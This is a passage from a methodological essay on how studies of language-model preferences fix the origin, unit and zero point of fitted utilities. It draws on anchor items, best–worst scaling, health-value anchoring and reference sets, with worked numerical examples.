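One response is to balance the topics. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has language models choose between two tasks and then complete the one they chose. It draws 20 questions from each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and adds 20 "leisure" questions, so no category dominates an average over the set. But the balance still depends on what counts as a category, and splitting relationship advice into two categories of 20 would double its weight.

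Researchers can test part of this dependence by resampling. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* draws 1,000 random samples from its items, with some items repeated and others left out, and refits the utilities each time. It does this to examine decisiveness, defined as the average distance of the predicted choice probabilities from 50%. Applying the same procedure to m and s would show how much they depend on the particular items in the list. It wouldn't show how m and s would change if researchers added a topic that the list doesn't cover.

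### When the unit rests on a poorly measured outcome

The asteroid's utility of −9 is an assumed value. If the language model rejects the asteroid every time, the asteroid's fitted utility depends on the penalty or stopping rule used in the fit. That choice then affects the score of every other outcome through s.

The following table shows the standardized utilities of all five outcomes. Before standardizing, the four gifts still have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the asteroid has its utility from the earlier examples with 20 unanimous answers.

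| What determines the asteroid's utility | Asteroid's utility | Score of $10 | Gap between $10 and $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with τ = 1 | −1.76 | −0.52 | 1.83 |
| Penalty with τ = 3 | −2.58 | −0.36 | 1.57 |
| Penalty with τ = 10 | −3.31 | −0.25 | 1.38 |
| Program stops at a slope of 0.001 | −4.2 | −0.14 | 1.20 |
| Stipulated value | −9 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The gap varies by about a third across the first four rows, even though they use identical answers. The choices among the four gifts are well measured in every row, so the uncertainty comes entirely from an outcome unrelated to money.

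This is hard to detect from the asteroid's own score. The squares of n standardized scores always add up to n, and the scores add up to zero, so no score can be further from zero than √(n − 1). For five outcomes that limit is 2, so a check for outliers beyond two standard deviations would find none. If the asteroid's utility falls from −4.2 to −90, its score moves only from −1.83 to −2.00, while the gap between the scores for $10 and $500,000 shrinks from 1.20 to 0.08.

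The same problem will usually be much milder with hundreds of outcomes, because each one contributes less to s. It could still be serious if a language model always chooses any other outcome over a group of catastrophes. The distance between the catastrophes and the other outcomes would then depend on the fitting procedure and could account for much of the variance.

### Range, median and other ways to set the scale

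Other scaling rules use other statistics of the outcome set. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, an Alignment Forum post on making different utility functions comparable, describes several. One of them, max-min normalisation, fixes the highest and lowest utilities. With the lowest set to 0 and the highest to 1, $10, the kayak, the horse and $500,000 score 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Adding the asteroid, whose utility before scaling is −9, changes these scores to 0.75, 0.83, 0.92 and 1.

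This rule is easy to explain, since each score is an outcome's position between the worst and the best. But two outcomes determine the scale, and they are the two most likely to have won or lost all their comparisons. For example, the utilities that Autenrieth fitted to GPT-5.1's choices between classroom scenarios run from −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, to 6.62, for adapting automatically to a visual impairment. The second-lowest is −6.89. Leaving out the lowest scenario would reduce the range from 16.27 to 13.51 and make every remaining gap 20% larger on the max-min scale. It would reduce the standard deviation s by only 1% to 3% if the other 143 utilities have a mean near zero and a standard deviation between 3 and 5.

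The post also describes a max-mean normalisation, which sets the difference between the highest utility and the average to a fixed amount. An agent that knows nothing about its own utilities can do no better than choose at random, which gives it the average, while an agent that knows them can choose the best outcome. The difference is therefore the most utility the ignorant agent would give up to learn what it wants. This value depends on the outcome set, because the agent chooses at random from that set. Adding bad outcomes lowers the average, which makes the information more valuable and the unit larger. Another of the post's rules uses the mean difference, the average distance between the utilities of pairs of outcomes. Extreme outcomes affect it somewhat less than they affect the standard deviation, because it doesn't square the distances.

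A common way to reduce the influence of extremes is to subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, the distance between the points a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. The four gifts have a median of 1.5 and, if the quartiles are interpolated between neighbouring utilities, an interquartile range of 1.5, so they score −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. Adding the asteroid changes their scores to −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, whether its utility is −9 or −90.

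The next table compares the gap between $10 and $500,000 under all five rules. The last column adds the nine small boats instead of the asteroid.

| Unit of the scale | Four outcomes | Asteroid at −9 | Asteroid at −90 | Nine boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.68 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 4.53 |
| Range | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Highest minus mean | 2.00 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 1.63 |
| Mean difference | 1.80 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 5.09 |
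| Interquartile range | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | undefined |

Dividing by the interquartile range works best with the asteroid and worst with the boats. When ten of the 13 outcomes have a utility of 1, both quartiles equal 1 and the rule requires dividing by zero. If the boats differed slightly in utility, the range would be tiny, and the standardized gap between $10 and $500,000 would be enormous.

Changing the mix of topics can also affect the interquartile range more than the standard deviation. In the example with gifts and catastrophes, assume that utilities within each topic follow a bell curve. When the share of catastrophes rises from 10% to 50%, the lower quartile moves from among the gifts to the middle of the catastrophes, and the interquartile range grows from 1.56 to 5. A 3-unit gap therefore falls from 1.93 to 0.60 when divided by the interquartile range, compared with a fall from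 1.66 to 1.11 when divided by the standard deviation.

The median and interquartile range are a sensible choice if the main worry is a few badly measured extremes. The standardized utilities still depend on the outcome set, because any summary of the set will change when its composition changes enough. Researchers can avoid this by computing the summaries over the same reference set in every study, which is one form of anchoring.

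### How recent studies set the origin and unit

Published studies follow several conventions, and their numbers can look alike. A reader can sometimes tell from the values that a table isn't standardized, even without a description of the method. The squares of standardized scores must add up to the number of outcomes, so the squares of Autenrieth's 144 utilities would add up to 144 if they were standardized. The squares of the three lowest alone, −9.65, −6.89 and −6.85, add up to about 188. The utilities therefore aren't standardized, and comparing them with scores from another study wouldn't show that GPT-5.1 has unusually strong views about education.

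*AI Revealed Preferences* takes its unit from the choice probabilities. It multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400/ln(10) to put them on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a language model picks the kayak over $10 in 84% of answers, the kayak scores 290 points higher, and adding an asteroid to the outcome set doesn't change that. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* also keeps its unit independent of the set's spread, by fixing σ at 1. Both conventions preserve information about how decisive the model's choices are, which standardizing removes.

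In the persona study, all seven fits use the same 6,000 tasks, so differences in the task list can't explain differences between personas. But each persona has its own utilities, so the mean and standard deviation still differ, which affects the study's comparison of each persona with the ordinary assistant. Suppose a persona has the assistant's utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $10, the kayak and the horse, but values $500,000 at 7 instead of 3. Its standardized scores are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67. The horse's score is 0.63 lower than the assistant's and the score for $10 is 0.41 higher, although the two make the same choices between $10, the kayak and the horse. A change to one task among 6,000 would have a negligible effect, but if a persona strongly favours or rejects a whole topic, its utilities for other topics could appear to have changed too.

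### Centring each domain separately

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, studies four domains: religions (168 outcomes), animals (156), countries (150) and political policies (136). It fits a separate Thurstonian model for each language model and domain and sets the mean utility in each fit to zero, so each language model has four zeros, one for each domain. Its description of the fit doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation.

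The effect is clearest for outcomes that save a single person. For Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, saving one human has a utility of +2.17 in the animal domain, saving one Christian has −2.15 in the religion domain, and saving one person from the United States has −1.42 in the country domain. The animal domain contains many outcomes that save cockroaches, jellyfish and other animals, so saving one human is far above its average. In the religion domain every outcome saves people, up to 1,000 of them, so saving one person is near the bottom. The difference in sign is therefore not evidence that the language model likes saving humans and dislikes saving Christians or Americans.

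Putting scores from different domains in one list can produce absurd comparisons. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one Christian has a utility of −1.95 and saving 60 cockroaches has a utility of −1.94. If these scores shared a scale, the language model would be indifferent between the two. Yet within the animal domain, saving one human has a utility of +2.15, about four units above saving 60 cockroaches.

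For MiMo, if saving "one human" and saving "one Christian" have the same underlying utility and the unit is the same in both domains, then the average religion outcome lies 2.17 + 2.15 = 4.32 units above the average animal outcome. Neither assumption follows from the data, because no language model in the study chose between outcomes from different domains. The domains' relative positions and units are therefore undetermined.

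The study's main experiment offers language models high-utility and low-utility outcomes as rewards for good writing. It avoids the problem because it always takes both outcomes from the same domain. The problem is more likely to affect the study's analysis of absolute utilities, which tests whether rewards with higher utilities lead to better writing than a prompt that names no reward, and finds no reliable trend. The paper reports a single slope, which suggests that it pools the domains. A utility of about −2 would then stand for saving one person in some trials and saving one cockroach in others, which could hide a real trend. A separate regression on the difference between the two rewards' utilities is better evidence for the null result, because differences within a domain don't depend on where its zero lies and the regression also adjusts for domain. It estimates that each additional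 unit of difference multiplies the odds of the high-utility text winning by 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.14.

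## Using anchor items to fix the origin and the unit

The four domains in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* have unrelated scales because the language models never compared outcomes from different domains. If the researchers had added the same two outcomes to every domain, such as receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, they could have measured religions, animals, countries and policies against the same pair. Shared outcomes like these are called anchor items. Researchers include them in every study, give them fixed values by convention, and report fitted utilities relative to them as anchored scores.

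### One anchor or two

A single anchor L fixes the origin but not the unit. The researcher subtracts the anchor's utility μL from each item's utility μ to get that item's score, μ − μL. Adding a constant b to all utilities doesn't change the scores, because b cancels. But multiplying all utilities by a also multiplies every score by a, so the unit has to come from somewhere else, such as the noise unit.

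A second anchor H supplies the unit. The researcher gives L a score of 0 and H a score of 1, and every outcome gets:

v = (μ − μL) / (μH − μL)

The score v is the outcome's position on the way from L to H. Outcomes worse than L have negative scores, and outcomes better than H have scores above 1. Because v is a ratio of utility differences, a positive affine transformation leaves it unchanged:

[(aμ + b) − (aμL + b)] / [(aμH + b) − (aμL + b)] = a(μ − μL) / [a(μH − μL)] = v

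The formula uses three utilities and no mean or standard deviation of the outcome set, so other outcomes can affect v only by changing one of those three. In practice, this happens only when the researcher refits the model and the estimates shift slightly.

If $10 is L and $500,000 is H in the running example, the kayak scores (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0.33, whether or not the asteroid is in the set.

| Outcome | Standardized, four outcomes | Standardized, asteroid added | Anchored, with or without the asteroid |
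|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Horse | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Kayak | −0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| $10 | −1.34 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Asteroid | – | −1.95 | −3 |

Either standardized column gives the same anchored scores, because standardizing is a positive affine transformation. With the asteroid included, for example, the kayak scores (0.37 − 0.14)/(0.83 − 0.14) = 0.33. The asteroid's poorly determined utility now distorts the scores much less. If a strong penalty moves that utility from −9 to −1.76, the asteroid's score changes from −3 to −0.59 and the kayak's stays at 0.33.

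If the language model follows the expected utility property, a score between 0 and 1 is also the probability that makes the model indifferent between the item and a lottery, where the lottery gives the anchor at 1 with that probability and the anchor at 0 otherwise. The 2/3 found earlier for the horse is an example.

Like standardizing, anchoring discards information about how decisive a model is. Researchers can keep this information by reporting the anchor gap, μH − μL, in noise units. The gap converts differences in v back to choice probabilities, as s does for standardized scores. For the choice between the horse and the kayak, an anchor gap of 3 gives a probability of 84%, while the nearly indifferent model's gap of 0.3 gives 54%.

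Some studies set the origin from the whole set of outcomes instead of from a named item. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weights a language model's errors by their costs, fits Bradley–Terry utilities η to its test items and defines the cost of an error on an item as 2 × exp(η − median η). Because the exponential turns a shift in utility into a multiplication of cost, setting the median item's cost to 2 also fixes the unit of cost. Adding a batch of trivial items would lower the median and raise the cost of every existing item by the same factor, which using a named anchor item would prevent. Neither rule would stop noise from changing the ratios between costs. The costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, a ratio of about 1,480, but if noisier answers had halved every fitted difference in utility, the ratio would have been about 38.

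### The error in an anchored score

The anchors are estimates too, and their errors enter every score. If the estimate of μL is slightly too high by an amount e, v falls by (1 − v)e/(μH − μL). If μH is too high by e, v falls by ve/(μH − μL). Squaring these effects and adding them, while ignoring covariances between the three estimates, gives:

Var(v) ≈ [Var(μ) + (1 − v)²·Var(μL) + v²·Var(μH)] / (μH − μL)²

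Var here means the squared standard error of an estimate. It is neither the Thurstonian variance of an outcome nor the variance of the outcome set. With standard errors of 0.1 for all three utilities, the formula gives:

| Anchor gap | Score v | Standard error of v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.22 |

A narrow gap between the anchors magnifies every error because the formula divides by it. Errors also grow for outcomes far from the anchors, even when the gap is wide. At v = 5, the formula multiplies the errors in the two anchors by 4 and 5. The anchors then contribute 98% of the variance, compared with a third at v = 0.5, so measuring the outcome itself more carefully would barely make its score more precise.

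A standard error of 0.1 is also hard to achieve. It implies a standard error of 0.14 for the gap between the anchors. With 20 answers per step, the chain from $10 through the kayak and the horse to $500,000 gives a standard error of 0.58, and reaching 0.14 through that chain alone would take about 340 answers per step. A full study gives a smaller standard error because it has many chains between the anchors, but a researcher who asks only a few questions about the anchors shouldn't expect 0.1.

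The formula fails when the gap isn't clearly different from zero. If the true gap is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.14, the estimated gap has about an 8% chance of being negative, which would reverse the order of all the scores. The formula also leaves out the covariances between the three estimates. These estimates enter v with weights of 1, −(1 − v) and −v, which add up to zero, so an error that shifts all three by the same amount cancels. If the estimates have equal positive covariances, the formula overstates the error. It is safer to resample the language model's answers, refit the utilities and recompute v each time, because the spread of the results includes the covariances.

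### Anchored best–worst scaling

Survey researchers encountered the problem of a missing origin in best–worst scaling (MaxDiff), where respondents see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. Lattery (2010), in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, imagines two respondents who rank every item identically, though one considers all the items important and the other none. Because they make the same choices, they get the same fitted utilities.

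Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tests a remedy from Jordan Louviere, who invented best–worst scaling. After choosing the best and worst of four items, respondents say whether all four are important, none are, or only some are. Orme adds the threshold of importance to the model as an extra item with a utility of zero. If the answer is "all", every item beats the threshold, and if it is "none", every item loses to it. If the answer is "some", the best item beats the threshold and the worst loses to it. Important items therefore get positive utilities and unimportant ones get negative ones.

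Orme's test used 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. A first group of 111 people chose among all of them. Orme then split the features into the 12 highest-scoring and the 12 lowest-scoring, and showed each new respondent only one list. This is a demanding test, because ordinary best–worst data would have left the lists unconnected, like the groups of outcomes that were never compared. Among respondents who had first written down what mattered to them, using the threshold as a common anchor placed all 12 features on the stronger list above all 12 on the weaker one. The combined scores from the two lists matched the original scores with an R² of 0.95. The follow-up question added only about three seconds to each task.

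The experiment also shows that a single anchor can't fix the unit. The threshold gave both lists the same zero, but people who saw the weaker list answered less consistently, which made the differences between their scores smaller. A second anchor common to both lists could have corrected an overall difference in noise. Orme therefore calls the scores "anchored" rather than "absolute", and adds that one person's threshold of importance may not match another's.

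A threshold can also depend on the list of items. Lattery compares Louviere's procedure with a direct one, in which respondents answer the choice questions and then tick every item on the list that is "very important". Some respondents worked with 20 items and others with only 12 of them. The share of people who placed a given item above the threshold changed more between the long and short lists with the direct procedure than with Louviere's. Lattery attributes this to respondents judging each item against the others on the screen. This kind of anchor brings back part of the dependence on the outcome set that anchoring is supposed to remove.

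How the answers were coded mattered even more. An early version of Louviere's procedure ignored the answer "some are important, some are not", which made up 72% of the responses. Lattery found that the fitted utilities then had the right pattern of signs (all positive, all negative or mixed) for only 50 of 163 respondents. Including those answers raised the number to 162. Without them, the threshold had appeared in too few comparisons, and those comparisons were unrepresentative.

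Importance isn't the same as goodness, and whether any threshold can separate good outcomes from bad ones is a separate problem.

### Health values anchored at dead and full health

Health economists use two anchors, dead at 0 and full health at 1. This scale lets them measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in a state valued at 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a year in full health. Choices between descriptions of health aren't enough to place the states on this scale, so researchers need additional answers, as *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* explains.

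Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, work through one way of doing this. They interviewed people in England aged 65 and over about a questionnaire that describes quality of life by five attributes, each with four levels. Respondents considered 16 descriptions each. If they thought a description was worse than their own life, they also had to answer whether it was a life worth living. The calculation has four steps:

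1. A model fitted to the comparisons with death puts the worst description at 0, a description with the second-lowest level of every attribute at 2.942, and death at −0.993.
2. The better description is therefore (2.942 + 0.993)/0.993 = 3.96 times as far from death as the worst one. Dividing one distance by the other removes the unknown amount of noise, which is why Flynn and colleagues need two descriptions and not one.
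3. A second and more precise set of values, from respondents' choices of the best and worst attributes, has the worst description at 0, the better one at 0.556 and full quality of life at 1. To keep the ratio of 3.96, death must lie at −0.188 on this scale.
4. With death as L and full quality of life as H, the worst description scores 0.188/1.188 = 0.16 and the better one scores 0.744/1.188 = 0.63.

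They use the data only as an illustration, since nobody designed this questionnaire to produce quality-adjusted life years. They are in fact arguing against the method. Only 26% of respondents judged any description to be worse than death, and at least 14% volunteered that life is always worth living, or words to that effect. For someone who would never choose death, it is an outcome that always loses, and Flynn and colleagues prove that it then has no finite value. The fitted distance for the whole sample then depends on how many such people it contains. To show how much, they resampled their respondents in different proportions:

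| Share who judged some description worse than death | Value of the worst description | Value of the better description |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 75% | −0.13 | 0.50 |

The worst description changes from better than death to worse than death. Full quality of life is defined as 1 in every row, so the scores nearest the troublesome anchor change most.

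Using the asteroid as an anchor would cause similar trouble if the language model always rejects it. With the asteroid at 0 and $500,000 at 1, the same set of answers gives receiving $10 a score of 0.37 if the fit uses a strong penalty (τ = 1), 0.52 with a weak one (τ = 10), and 0.58 if the program simply stops when the slope falls below 0.001. All the anchored scores become unreliable in this way, whereas including the asteroid as an ordinary outcome would affect only its own.

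Other methods for locating death give other values. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, had 299 British adults value the worst state in a standard health questionnaire, for themselves and for a ten-year-old child, by four methods:

- Rating the state and being dead on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Time trade-off, where the respondent compares ten years in the state followed by ten healthy years with t healthy years. The value is (t − 10)/10 at the t that makes the two lives equally good.
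- Choosing between states that last for different numbers of years.
- Choosing between ten years in a state and immediate death, with the state changing after each answer until the respondent's dividing line is known to within about 16 states.

For the child, the median value was exactly 0 by time trade-off and −0.36 by the search for a dividing line, while the simplest model of the choices with durations gave +0.06. For the adult, the search gave a median of −0.50 and the duration model gave −0.80. Two other models fitted to the same duration choices gave −0.47 and −0.23, so the values depended on how the answers were analysed as well as on the question. The worst state nevertheless had a higher value for the child than for the adult under all four methods. That ordering is much more reliable than any of the values or their signs.

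*Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments* reports that, among 400 people in Barcelona, ill health looked worse when values were rescaled with time trade-off answers than when "dead" was included among the choices. Webb, O’Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, prefer ratings of three states, including dead, mainly because the task is easy for respondents. They also calculate how much each respondent influences the result and repeat the analysis without the most influential ones. The same check would suit language-model studies, which could leave out a prompt wording or an item compared with the anchor instead of a person.

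### Reporting several pairs of anchors

The main criticism of anchoring is that anything peculiar about an anchor enters every score. Take the persona from the earlier example, which differs from the assistant only in valuing $500,000 at 7 instead of 3. Three pairs of anchors describe the change differently:

| Anchors (0 and 1) | Kayak, assistant → persona | Horse, assistant → persona | $500,000, assistant → persona |
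|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $500,000 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.29 | 1 → 1 |
| $10 and horse | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1 → 1 | 1.50 → 3.50 |
| Kayak and horse | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 6 |

A reader who saw only the top row would conclude that the persona has lost interest in kayaks and horses. In the other rows, the change appears in the money instead. The anchored scores can't show which description is right, because that depends on whether the persona and the assistant value the gap between a pair of anchors equally. Any comparison between models has this problem. But reporting all three rows at least warns the reader that the result for the kayak depends on the anchors.

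Shah and colleagues make a similar suggestion for health values, that future studies could keep several anchoring methods and triangulate across them. For fitted utilities this costs almost nothing, since the researcher can use the same answers for every pair. Readers can even do it themselves from a complete table of anchored scores. If the new anchors L′ and H′ have scores vL′ and vH′ under the old pair, the new score of any outcome is:

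v′ = (v − vL′) / (vH′ − vL′)

For example, changing the anchors from $10 and $500,000 to $10 and the horse changes the assistant's utility for the kayak from 0.33 to 0.33/0.67 = 0.50. Converting the standard errors is harder because it also requires the covariances between the estimated utilities.

Agreement between pairs is most informative when the pairs have little in common. Pairs that all use $500,000 share any peculiarity of large gifts of money, so five of them would be little better than one.

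### Frozen reference sets

Researchers can also standardize on a fixed reference set R of many outcomes instead of two. They choose R once, include it in every study, and compute the mean mR and standard deviation sR of μ over the outcomes in R only. Every outcome, inside or outside R, then gets the score (μ − mR)/sR. A positive affine transformation changes μ to a·μ + b, mR to a·mR + b and sR to a·sR, so a and b cancel as before.

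If the four gifts are the reference set, they keep their original scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whatever else the researcher adds. The asteroid then gets a score of (−9 − 1.5)/1.118 = −9.4, compared with only −1.95 when it was part of the set that determined the unit.

A larger reference set also averages out errors in individual anchors. If it has k outcomes, and every utility has an independent standard error of e, an outcome outside the set with a score of z has a standard error of about:

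(e/sR) × √(1 + (1 + z²)/k)

Using two anchors is the special case k = 2, where mR is their midpoint and sR is half the gap between them. If the gap is 3, the distant outcome at v = 5 has z = 9, with a standard error of 0.43. With 20 reference outcomes and the same sR of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.15.

Rankings of language models have a similar problem, because new models keep joining the pool. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), adding one model moved the Bradley–Terry score of an existing model, DeepSeek V3, from 1963 to 1981. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, avoids such shifts by comparing each new system only with a frozen set of 20 anchors. With 70 prompts, each system requires 1,400 judgments, however many systems have already been tested. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the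 anchor set, the same judge with the same prompt and settings, and the same method of combining the judgments. A study of utilities would need to keep the equivalent conditions constant, including the wording of the forced-choice question, the temperature and the assumed noise distribution.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) also recommends fixed items, but because human judges become more demanding over time. Models that stayed unchanged in the evaluation pool show how far the standard has moved, and adjusting for that movement also removed the drift from models that weren't used to estimate it. The paper notes that an unchanged model still receives new prompts, so a fixed prompt with a fixed answer would be a stricter anchor. It also advises reporting an unadjusted current measure alongside the adjusted one, since people's needs may really have risen.

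A reference set's zero is harder to interpret than $10 because it is the average of a list. Researchers still have to choose the items, though they share that choice. A reference set also needs many more comparisons than two anchors do, and the utilities of some items may shift between studies, so researchers have to check for this when they link separate fits.

### Choosing the anchors

The two anchors should be far apart in utility, with enough outcomes between them to measure the gap through mixed answers. Their order should also be beyond doubt, because a gap near zero makes every score unstable. Outcomes that differ only in quantity are good candidates. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an average rank correlation of 0.9998 across 21 fits between fitted utility and the number of members of the same religion, species or country saved. The order of saving one person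 and saving 1,000 people would therefore be safe to assume.

An anchor should be something the language model will readily choose or reject. The same study counts each unusable reply as half a vote for each option, which pulls the choice probability towards 50%. Suppose one anchor is truly 2 noise units above a neighbouring outcome, but the model refuses to answer a fifth of the time. The recorded probability of choosing the anchor would fall from 98% to 88%, and the fitted distance from 2 to about 1.2 noise units. If refusals are common for one anchor and rare for the other outcomes, they could distort the unit of the whole scale.

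The wording of an anchor item has to stay identical in every study. "You receive $500,000" and "The user receives $500,000" are different outcomes, and a language model may value them very differently. Changing the currency or adding an explanation may also change how the model values the item.

Anchors also need comparisons with many other outcomes across the whole scale, so that an odd response to one pairing has little influence. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure for selecting pairs favours outcomes that have had few comparisons, which spreads the questions fairly evenly. That is sensible for a general ranking, but errors in the anchors affect every anchored score, so a study that reports such scores should ask more questions about the anchors than about other outcomes.

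Finally, the anchors should not be part of the hypothesis being tested. If a researcher wants to know whether extra training has made a language model value money more, $10 and $500,000 are the wrong anchors, because their scores are fixed at 0 and 1 both before and after the training. Any real change would appear in the scores of other outcomes, such as kayaks and horses. It is better to choose anchors from an unrelated topic, before seeing the results. 500 outcomes give 124,750 possible pairs, and some of them will make almost any conclusion look good.

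## Finding a zero point between good and bad outcomes

To tell whether a language model would rather have an outcome than go without it, a researcher needs a zero point, the utility level that separates good outcomes from bad ones. An anchored score of 0 only means that an outcome is as good as the lower anchor, and a standardized score of 0 only means that it is average for its outcome set.

Suppose this level is 0.5 in the running example, halfway between $10 and the kayak. The model would then slightly prefer not to receive $10, perhaps because of the paperwork. Among the four gifts, a utility of 0.5 has a standardized score of (0.5 − 1.5)/1.118 = −0.89. The kayak is good, but its score of −0.45 makes it look bad. Adding the asteroid to the set moves the zero point to a score of 0.25, and $10 then looks good because it scores 0.14, even though it is still below the zero point. Even in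 a set of only catastrophes, some would have positive scores.

More choices between single outcomes wouldn't help find the zero point, because a language model that welcomes all four gifts can make the same choices as one that dislikes all four, as with Lattery's two survey respondents. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) discusses how this limit affects the study of differences between human judges.

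### What a zero point adds

Subtracting the zero point z from every fitted utility μ gives a signed utility, μ − z. As with a single anchor item, the subtraction removes the constant b but not the factor a. The signs and ratios of signed utilities are therefore meaningful within one model, but their unit is still arbitrary.

| Outcome | Utility | Signed utility, z = 0.5 | Stretched utility | Signed utility, z = 55 |
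|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | −0.5 | 50 | −5 |
| Kayak | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 5 |
| Horse | 2 | 1.5 | 70 | 15 |
| $500,000 | 3 | 2.5 | 80 | 25 |

On both scales the horse is three times as good as the kayak. If the language model follows the expected utility property, it should therefore be indifferent between a kayak for certain and a lottery that gives a horse with probability 1/3 and a neutral outcome otherwise.

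Ratios are very sensitive to where the zero point lies, especially when one of the outcomes is close to it:

| Zero point | Kayak | Horse | Horse divided by kayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

The signs are the same in all three rows, and $10 is bad in each. A researcher with a rough zero point can often report which outcomes are good and which are bad, but should be much more careful about saying how many times better one is than another.

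### Comparing outcomes with "nothing happens"

The simplest way to look for a zero point is to add "Nothing happens" to the outcome set and use its fitted utility as z. In the running example, the model would pick the kayak over "Nothing happens" in 69% of answers, and "Nothing happens" over $10 equally often. If the researcher asks each question 20 times and already knows the utilities of $10 and the kayak, the standard error of z is about 0.2. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is the whole range of the table above.

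The calculation uses "nothing happens" as its single anchor item and works whether or not that outcome is neutral, so its neutrality is an extra assumption. The utility of "nothing" may also depend on the outcome it is paired with. For example, it could be lower when the alternative is a gift than when the alternative is an asteroid strike. No single z would then fit. A researcher can check for this by estimating z separately from mildly good and mildly bad outcomes. Catastrophes are of little use for this check, because the model would choose "nothing" every time.

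It is also unclear what should count as "nothing" when the outcomes are experiences. For a language model, it could be an empty conversation or no conversation at all, and the two may have different utilities.

### Choices between bundles

Bundles avoid the need for a neutral item. Suppose the researcher adds the outcome "You receive a kayak and a horse" and assumes that the signed utility of a bundle is the sum of the signed utilities of its parts. For outcomes x and y:

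μxy − z = (μx − z) + (μy − z)

which rearranges to:

z = μx + μy − μxy

If the bundle has a fitted utility of 2.5, then z = 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5. The bundle makes it possible to solve for z because z appears once on the left and twice on the right. Choices between single outcomes can't determine z because it appears once on each side and cancels.

A bundle can also show the sign of an outcome directly. If the model prefers a kayak alone to a kayak with $10, then adding the $10 makes the outcome worse. Concluding that $10 is bad on its own requires only the weaker assumption that its sign is the same with or without the kayak.

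It is a strong assumption that utilities add up. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, which asks whether well-being can be summed across people, Nebel (2023) explains that addition makes sense only if there is a natural way of joining the things measured ("concatenation") that satisfies the axioms of extensive measurement. Laying two rods end to end satisfies those axioms for length. Joining two outcomes with "and" may not satisfy them for utility, since a second kayak is worth less than the first and a paddle is worth more with a kayak than without one.

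The estimated zero point can shift a lot when the utility of a bundle differs modestly from the sum of its parts. If utilities add, the kayak and the horse together have a signed utility of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If the model instead values the pair at 1.6, a fifth less, the fitted utility of the bundle is 2.1 and the formula gives z = 0.9. The horse then appears to be 11 times as good as the kayak, rather than 3 times.

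Comparing estimates of z from many bundles gives a partial check. Four gifts make six pairs, and each pair gives its own estimate. If the estimates disagree by more than their standard errors, the utilities aren't additive. If they agree, they could still all be wrong by the same amount. For example, a model that marks down every bundle by 0.4 because the description is long would give z = 0.9 instead of 0.5 for all six pairs. Bundles of three can reveal a fixed penalty like this. The sum of the separate utilities minus the utility of the bundle is z plus the penalty for two outcomes and 2z plus the penalty for three. Subtracting the first from the second leaves z. But if the penalty doubles when a third item joins the bundle, the subtraction leaves z plus the original penalty.

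### Separate judgements of good and bad

Researchers can also ask whether each outcome is good or bad, and put z at the utility where "good" and "bad" are equally likely. Louviere's follow-up question about importance works on the same principle. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, also adds questions to place best–worst scores on an absolute scale. He notes that best–worst choices avoid scale-use bias, which is some people's habit of giving high or low numbers to everything. A rating added to find the zero can bring that bias back, because anyone who rates generously will seem to have a lower zero point.

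The midpoint of a rating scale isn't necessarily neutral. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects survey estimates of the neutral point on a 0–10 scale of human well-being, which range from 0.56 to 6.05. A life rated 4 is therefore good by the lowest estimate and bad by the highest. The Green Book, the UK government's guide to appraising policies, cites an estimate of 2, but the Happier Lives Institute advises against relying on that estimate because the sample was small and the original paper isn't available.

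### The AI Wellbeing study

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues, studies 56 language models and reports a zero point that separates a model's good experiences from its bad ones. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the method in his October 2026 critique, *Do bots feel bad?* The researchers generated transcripts of conversations in more than 300 categories, from clerical chores to abuse, and put two at a time into a model's context as if the model had taken part in them. They then asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They did the same with images and audio clips.

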